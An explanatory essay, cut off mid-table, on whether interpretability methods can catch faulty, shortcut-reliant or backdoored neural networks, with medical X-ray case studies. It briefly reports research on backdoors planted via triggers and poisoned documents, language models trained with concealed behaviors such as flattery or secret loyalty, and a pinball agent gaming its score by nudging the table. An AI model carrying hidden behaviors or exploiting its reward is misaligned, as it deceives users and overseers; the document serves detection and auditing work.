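# Interpretability as a Safeguard for Deployed Neural Networks, and Its Limits

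## What it means to use an explanation as a safeguard

Interpretability research tries to find out why a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes its rules down, so nobody can check them by reading the code. People who build, buy or use these networks often hear that explanations fill this gap and will let them catch a model that is faulty or has been tampered with. An explanation is any output meant to tell a person why a model behaves as it does, from a heatmap laid over an image to a sentence of text. Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are computed for a model that was not designed to explain itself.

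*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that shows what using an explanation as a safeguard involves. An engineer who trains networks to detect knee arthritis in X-rays receives a finished model that a hospital is about to put into service. Without the engineer knowing, the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays. This could happen if, say, most of the arthritic knees in the training data came from one specialist clinic that stamps its images. Suppose also that the model scores well on every image available for testing. The question is whether she can discover the fault from explanations before patients depend on the model.

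### Why the test score does not help

Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. This guards against a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not against one that relies on the tag, because a random split puts tagged images into both parts. If every arthritic knee carries the tag and no healthy knee does, the rules "look for a narrowed joint" and "look for the tag" give the same answer on every test image, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish them.

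In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned the locations. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original test set, so only pictures that differ systematically from the training data could show which rule the network had learned.

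Something similar happened with data from real hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. On new images from the same two institutions, the model reached an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

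The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues makes the cause clearer. They assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so the ordinary test score improved while the model became less useful elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a comparable loss, with COVID-19 models losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

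### Four kinds of fault

The hospital tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Many researchers call this a spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding that a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the subject, because nothing in the data marks it as spurious. A spurious correlation can also exist in the data without the model using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and adds that the hospital an image came from may be identifiable from a model's internal numbers even if the model's diagnoses do not depend on the hospital.

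A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model on those would have accepted it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed only 250 doctored documents to plant a backdoor that made language models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They note that typical evaluations can miss such an attack.

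A hidden behavior is a tendency trained into a language model that the model does not disclose when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 such models for auditors to practice on. Some flatter the user, and others have a secret geopolitical loyalty. A hidden behavior does not need a secret trigger. Flattery, for example, can appear in almost any conversation, and the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

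The last kind is an error on an unusual input. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports an X-ray of a skull, with labels for lung diseases, in a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays. A classifier that can only answer "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" will give the skull one of those labels. Its training did not prepare it for such an input, though nobody has sabotaged it and it may rely on good evidence when the image does show a chest.

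### What the explanations take in and give out

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its internals, mainly its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, by how much it contributed to one possible output of a model. Software often draws the scores as a heatmap. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It grays out random patches of an image, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's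 behavior only for images close to the original.

Concept scores answer a question that the user chooses, such as how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". The method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, takes in example pictures of stripes (about 30 can be enough), a set of random pictures, and pictures of zebras. It first finds the direction in the network's activations that separates stripes from random pictures. For each zebra it then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra output. The result is one number for the whole class:

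concept score = zebra pictures for which the step raises the output ÷ all zebra pictures

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores stay consistent. To use this method, the engineer with the arthritis model would have to supply pictures of hospital tags, which she would do only if she already suspected them.

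Methods based on influential training examples rank the training examples by their effect on a single prediction. An example's effect is how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without it. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once per example, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate it from the slope and curvature of the model's error.

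Feature visualization makes a synthetic picture for one part of the network, such as a single neuron or a direction in its activations. It starts with a random image and changes it until that part responds as strongly as possible. A person then has to judge what the picture resembles.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. It outputs the features and their strengths without labels, so someone must still work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent does this for chest X-rays. For each feature, the agent receives a row of images with the patches that activate it most highlighted, and scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a spurious cue, such as a medical device or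 the image border).

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as harmful intent in a conversation, from a model's activations. It learns from activations on examples already labeled for that property, then outputs a probability for new activations. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, to track how confidence in a diagnosis develops from layer to layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

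The newest methods describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a natural language autoencoder, which turns a single activation vector, a long list of numbers from inside a language model, into a short text. It consists of two adapted copies of that language model. One writes the text, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the text alone. Training favors texts from which the numbers can be rebuilt, but this does not guarantee that the texts are true. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the texts sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation. Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

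### Who uses explanations, and for what

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a model before deployment from trust in one of its predictions. Different people make these judgments.

Before a model's release, its developers, engineers at the organization that will run it, and outside auditors examine it across many inputs and decide whether to deploy it. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

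Some explanations are meant to help a person decide whether to act on a particular output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can still compare these reasons with medical knowledge. This check is meant to prevent over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong.

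Investigation after an incident is again mostly work for developers and engineers, sometimes with auditors observing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. That led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This happened before the model's release, but the researchers worked as they would after a public failure, starting from a symptom and looking for its cause.

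These groups also need different kinds of explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) lists analyses of individual training examples for developers, reasons tied to medical features for clinicians, and summaries of the whole system for auditors, some of whom enforce legal duties to explain.

### The argument in five premises

Ribeiro and colleagues made an early version of the safeguard argument. They mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. A developer would struggle to notice this from the raw data and the predictions, but would easily see the problem in an explanation that listed the ID number among the reasons. They made the argument conditional on explanations being both faithful and intelligible, but those two conditions are not enough.

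The risk of relying on an explanation also depends on the conclusion the reader wants to draw. If a heatmap highlights the hospital tag, the engineer can paint over the tag and see whether the diagnosis changes, so a misleading heatmap wastes an afternoon of her time. But if she releases the model because a misleading heatmap looks clean, no later step corrects the mistake. A safeguard has to support this riskier inference, from a clean explanation to a sound model, which requires all five of the following premises to hold.

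1. The explanation is true of the model. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, whether or not people find it convincing. Suppose the heatmap highlights the knee joint although the diagnosis depends on the tag: the engineer sees sensible evidence and approves a faulty model. Explanations can also raise false suspicions. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component that concentrated on the corner of the picture, where hospitals print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They found it in a network trained on general photographs, before any training on X-rays. When they disabled it in a diagnostic model, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the images with this pattern and 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information. The result fits just as well with diagnoses that never depended on the text.

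2. The fault shows in the explanation. A heatmap can be faithful for every image the engineer inspects and still reveal nothing, if none of those images carries the tag. Backdoors make this worse, since only the attacker knows the trigger. The mark of a hospital need not be a tag, either. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize the hospital itself. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were enough, each on its own, to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A faithful heatmap of a model with that shortcut could cover most of the picture, lungs included, and look like nothing in particular. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on visible tags and stripes as well as on faint background blur for this reason.

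3. The reader recognizes the fault. The tag may stand out in the heatmap while the engineer takes it for noise, or for a harmless label that distinguishes left from right. Even specialists overlook such things. Zech and colleagues learned only by going through images by hand that one department's scans had inverted colors and distinctive printed text, which their network had been able to exploit all along. The reader may also be a doctor with a minute to spare or an AI agent with a scoring sheet.

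4. The reader learns more from the explanation than from cheaper checks. The engineer could run the model on X-rays from a second hospital. She could also paste the tag onto healthy knees and count how many diagnoses flip, which is how Adebayo and colleagues confirm that their own test models are faulty. If either check exposes the fault within the hour, the heatmap has added nothing, however accurate it is. The quantity to measure is uplift: how much better a person or an AI auditor does with a tool than without it. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to beat simple alternatives such as prompting, and the AI auditor of Sheshadri and colleagues did best with black-box tools. Cheap checks have gaps of their own, though. Pasting in the tag requires someone to suspect the tag. A second hospital may not expose a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors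 fit to treat them, because other hospitals fit the same drains. An explanation could earn its cost there.

5. What the inspection found still holds in use. Suppose the engineer does find the tag, retrains the model on cropped images and confirms that it now relies on the joint. A year later the hospital buys new scanners, or the developer updates the model with images that carry a different mark. Her finding was about the old model and the old images. According to Muhumuza and Kalenzi, large referral centers routinely pass chest X-ray models on to district hospitals and mobile clinics with different equipment, and nobody repeats the audit.

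How much each premise matters depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor with one patient has an explanation of that patient's image, so later changes to the scanners matter little, but recognizing a fault under time pressure matters a great deal. Investigators know the symptom and can choose inputs that bring it out, so the fault is much more likely to show. An engineer who inspects a model before release has neither advantage. She does not know which fault to look for, or whether there is one.

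## Cases in which explanations exposed a faulty model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the best-known cases of an explanation exposing a dangerous model. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers also tried a method that produced rules people could read, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

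A model trained on pneumonia patients' outcomes can learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model attributes the effect of the treatment to asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

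The discovery also ended the neural networks' chance of a clinical trial. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the networks, but the researchers inferred that they must have learned it because they were trained on the same data. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might contain other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look like low-risk patients. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that anyone could correct by changing one weight.

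Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of death = baseline + one term for each feature + terms for ten pairs of features

Each single-feature term is a graph showing how the risk score changes with, say, age or temperature. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data. The asthma pattern appeared again, in a graph that fell below zero for patients with asthma. A doctor could delete the term or redraw its graph. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more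 aggressive care, but left this for further investigation.

In a model built to be readable, the graphs are the model, so they cannot misdescribe it. Someone inspecting an ordinary neural network has to rely on a separate explanation, which may be inaccurate.

### LIME, step by step

LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction by fitting a small, readable model to the classifier's behavior near that input. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf, and the user wants to know why.

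In this invented example, the photograph has only three patches: the animal's face, the snow and the trees. LIME makes copies of the photograph with different patches grayed out and records the model's wolf probability for each copy. It represents each copy with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one, then fits its weighted sum of these numbers to the recorded probabilities.

Suppose the classifier's outputs for these copies happen to follow this formula, which LIME does not know:

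wolf probability = 0.10 + 0.10 × face + 0.65 × snow + 0.05 × trees

LIME sees only the last column of the table.

| Face | Snow | Trees | Wolf probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Hiding the face lowers the probability by 0.10, while hiding the snow leaves only 0.25. To find the weights, LIME minimizes the total error over all the copies:

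error = sum of [closeness to the original × (classifier's output − weighted sum)²]

Here the error is zero with weights of 0.65 for snow, 0.10 for the face and 0.05 for trees, and these weights are the explanation. A user learns from them that the classifier would probably call a snowy picture a wolf even without a wolf's face in it. The fifth row confirms this.

Real photographs have many more patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues kept only the ten most important. Real networks also rarely behave like a simple sum. If a classifier responds only when snow and trees appear together, no set of separate weights describes it exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that no selection of visible and hidden patches can explain. Users can partly judge whether the fit is poor from the remaining error on the altered copies.

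### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup posts

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

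The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were wrong only for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

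| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but its cause is open to doubt because no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Part of the rise from 12 to 25 could come from a second look. The task was also easy. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, perhaps helped by the two mistakes, and Ribeiro and colleagues had planted a fault that anyone can recognize once a heatmap highlights it. The study does support the claim that explanations can turn a vague suspicion into a definite one.

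Their other example is stronger in one respect, because nobody planted the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a well-known collection of online posts used to test text classifiers. The model reached 94.0% accuracy on the test set, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

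To see whether this mattered outside the collection, Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages on each subject. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on these pages, where guessing would give 50%. They then removed many of the misleading features from the posts and trained a second model on the result. It did worse than the first on the original test set, with 88.6%, but better on the web pages, with 69.0%, so a developer who went by the test score would have picked the worse model.

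People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better of the two models from explanations of a handful of posts. Others improved the faulty model by marking words for deletion. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes on average and produced models that did much better on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and did not notice the problem. This is some evidence that explanations can work better than the simpler check of examining mistakes, though the two studies had different participants.

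### The tag on the horse pictures

A similar fault went unnoticed in a standard collection of images. PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, and researchers had used it for years to compare image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes the statistics of many small image regions. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.60% and 80.45% respectively.

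Bach and colleagues explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that divides a model's output score among the pixels. It works backward from the output. At each step, a unit passes its share of the score down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

input's share = unit's share × (input's contribution ÷ all contributions to the unit)

If a unit holds 0.8 of the score and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2. Software adds up the shares from all the units until every pixel has a score, then draws the scores as a heatmap.

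The neural network's heatmap of a horse picture highlighted the horse, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had nearly all its heat in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Because one odd heatmap could be an accident, Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many horse pictures and found that the same corner stood out.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) checked the finding in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. When the researchers cut it out, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic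 but was reacting to unintended cues from people.

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may stop before finding the odd ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for every picture of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and groups those with similar patterns. A mathematical test indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person inspects the groups instead of every heatmap.

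The method found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it relied on the tag. Bach and colleagues had already found the tag without grouping, so this tested the method on a known fault.

The method then also found a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the edges of the others. In airplane pictures, this filling was mostly plain blue, because the sky reached the edge of the photograph. The network had learned to use the blue filling as a sign of an airplane. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this fault when they earlier went through heatmaps for all 20 kinds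 of object by hand.

The same researchers used heatmaps to study a network that played a computer version of pinball and scored far better than people. Late in training, the heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the corresponding games and saw the network nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch endlessly. A real pinball machine would stop the game after a few hard pushes. Anyone watching the game might have noticed this without a heatmap, so the heatmaps mainly helped the researchers decide which games to watch.

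*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents software that computes heatmaps, groups them and lets a person browse the groups. The paper reports that researchers have already used it to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used spectral relevance analysis to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with little data and put the shortcut in nearly all the examples of a class, as can happen in medicine. The method struggled with complex features and with very small groups of exceptions.

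### Shortcuts in X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* used several explanation methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The explanations indicated that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease. As one would expect of such models, they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. This result supports the explanations without depending on how anyone interprets a heatmap.

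Writers on this subject more often cite a pneumonia model. Delzer and Bender write that it based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each one. Experiments by Zech and colleagues provide evidence of this kind of shortcut, but explanations played a smaller part in them than Delzer and Bender suggest. Zech and colleagues analyzed image regions only for the network that recognized hospitals. Their evidence about pneumonia models came from altered training sets and the Indiana images.

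### Automated discovery in text classifiers

In the cases so far, a person had to look at explanations and spot something odd. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates much of this work for text classifiers. Its main test uses a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many contradictions in the standard training data contain a negative word such as "never", so a model can do well by relying on these words instead of comparing the sentences.

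A language model first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text, for example true if the second sentence contains a negation, so the software can run it on all the examples. The software keeps a pattern only if it correlates with the same label in two different parts of the data. Ten patterns passed this test.

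The next steps test whether the classifier uses these patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether the classifier gives a pattern's usual label unusually often on examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. For the patterns that pass, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably after the edit, they count the pattern as one the classifier exploits. In their audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

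They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020 that researchers still use as text classifiers. The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs. The pattern that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with contradiction in the data, so an inspector who looked only at the data would have raised a false alarm.

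Finding the patterns also helped repair the model. Ravuru and Srivastava reduced BERT's reliance on them by retraining it. Its accuracy on HANS, a separate test set built to expose models that use such shortcuts, rose by 12.6 percentage points to 65.0%.

These results are partly rediscoveries. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so the results could be checked against known ones. The procedure finds only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occurred in one example, the language model removed them together, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of each.

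The method is black-box because it does not use a classifier's activations. Its output still counts as an explanation because it identifies which features of a text drive the answer. A tested statement of this kind may be more useful for catching a faulty model than a heatmap whose meaning the reader has to guess.

### What the successful cases have in common

In these cases, someone could name the fault as soon as they saw the explanation. Snow, a copyright tag, the word "Posting" and a graph in which asthma makes pneumonia less deadly are all easy to recognize. Recognizing them took some knowledge of the subject but no understanding of how neural networks work. Many faults are harder to recognize from an explanation, such as reliance on a hospital's faint signature across a whole X-ray.

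In most of the cases, researchers also confirmed the fault with a test that did not depend on the explanation, by pasting the copyright tag onto a picture of a car, collecting new web pages or editing the sentences. In the asthma case, the confirmation came instead from knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics. The suspected errors about chest pain and lung disease were still unconfirmed in 2015. Where researchers ran a second test, the explanation was valuable because it suggested which test to run. Few people would otherwise think of adding a copyright tag to a picture of a car.

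Published successes don't show how often people approve a faulty model because its explanations look normal. Researchers write about the faults they find, and nobody can count the ones they overlooked. These cases hint that the number is not small. People examining heatmaps for exactly this sort of problem missed the blue edges of the airplane pictures. Bach and colleagues had listed airplanes among the objects for which their neural network relied least on the surroundings. In the pneumonia project, the rule that exposed the asthma problem did not alert anyone to the problems with chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana (2017) later asked in a talk what other "bad patterns" the rule-learning method had missed.

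Ravuru and Srivastava compared the discoveries of their automated procedure with a list made in advance, which is rarely possible. People had labeled mentions of eight demographic identities in a collection of online comments. Toxicity classifiers can wrongly treat such mentions as signs of abuse. Without seeing the labels, the procedure found patterns covering six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for individual words associated with toxicity found none. The comparison covers only the identities that someone had thought to label. To measure how often inspectors miss a fault, experimenters need models whose faults they know and the inspectors do not. Researchers have designed controlled tests of unknown shortcuts this way.

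## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An engineer whose heatmap looks clean has no suspicious feature to test, so she has to trust the method that produced it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

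People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

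Plausible explanations might still be faithful more often than implausible ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of language models' explanations, with GPT-4o grading plausibility. The sample was small, and even if the correlation were strong, some convincing explanations could be unfaithful.

No one can check a feature attribution without knowing exactly what its scores mean. A score of 0.6 for a patch of an image could mean that the output would fall by 0.6 if the patch turned black, or that the output rises by 0.6 for each unit of added brightness. The first claim can be true when the second is false.

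Stability is separate from faithfulness. An explanation method is stable if its explanations stay much the same when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often treat instability as a sign of unfaithfulness, assuming that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. But if a model's reasoning changes abruptly between two nearly identical images, a faithful explanation has to change too. A stable method can also be useless, as it would be if it always highlighted the center of the image.

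Retraining causes a related problem. Suppose the scans from one hospital have both a tag and inverted colors. One training run may produce a model that relies on the tag, while another, from a different random starting point, may produce one that relies on the colors. Accurate explanations of the two models would differ. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when correlated features can replace each other in this way, no method can rank every feature, be true of each model and give the same ranking after retraining. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average is stable, but it describes a group of models, of which the hospital uses only one.

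### One input, opposite answers

Many attribution methods start from the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output as one input feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that this slope can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slopes along the way:

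score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line. The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single feature:

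f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This output equals x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose x is the brightness of a hospital tag, f(x) is the model's probability of arthritis, and the tag in the engineer's image has a brightness of 2. The gradient there is 0 because the output is flat. From a baseline of 0 to the tag's brightness of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. From a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 throughout.

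| Method | Calculation | Score of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (2 − 0) × 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | (2 − 1) × 0 | 0 |

For the same model and image, the tag can thus appear to matter or not, depending on the baseline. All three calculations are correct. Dimming the tag slightly or by half would not change the diagnosis, but removing it would lower the probability from 1 to 0. The engineer wants to know what the model would do without the tag, so only the baseline of 0 answers her question, but she may not know which baseline her software uses.

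Sundararajan and colleagues used this function, with a baseline of 0, to criticize plain gradients. They advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, which would exclude 1 in this example. The choice is harder with real images. A black baseline is common, but the factor xᵢ − bᵢ then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the diagnosis depends on it. This is a problem when diagnosing a collapsed lung, because the escaped air appears dark.

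Methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. SHAP, a popular attribution method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes each feature causes. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, its output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

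The original argument for Integrated Gradients was that, among methods of its type, it alone satisfies certain reasonable rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new proofs based on different sets of rules. Even a flawless proof of this kind does not show that the rules fit an engineer's question.

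### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A heatmap should depend on the model it explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that recognizes objects in photographs and replaced its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. They worked layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmap each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heatmap for a photo of a bird looks just like the original, the original cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned.

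| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | takes the slope for each pixel | heatmap changed |
| GradCAM | scores coarse regions using a late layer | heatmap changed |
| Guided Backprop | takes the slope, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | hardly any change |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | hardly any change |
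| Integrated gradients | averages slopes from a baseline | looked similar, but positive and negative scores no longer matched |

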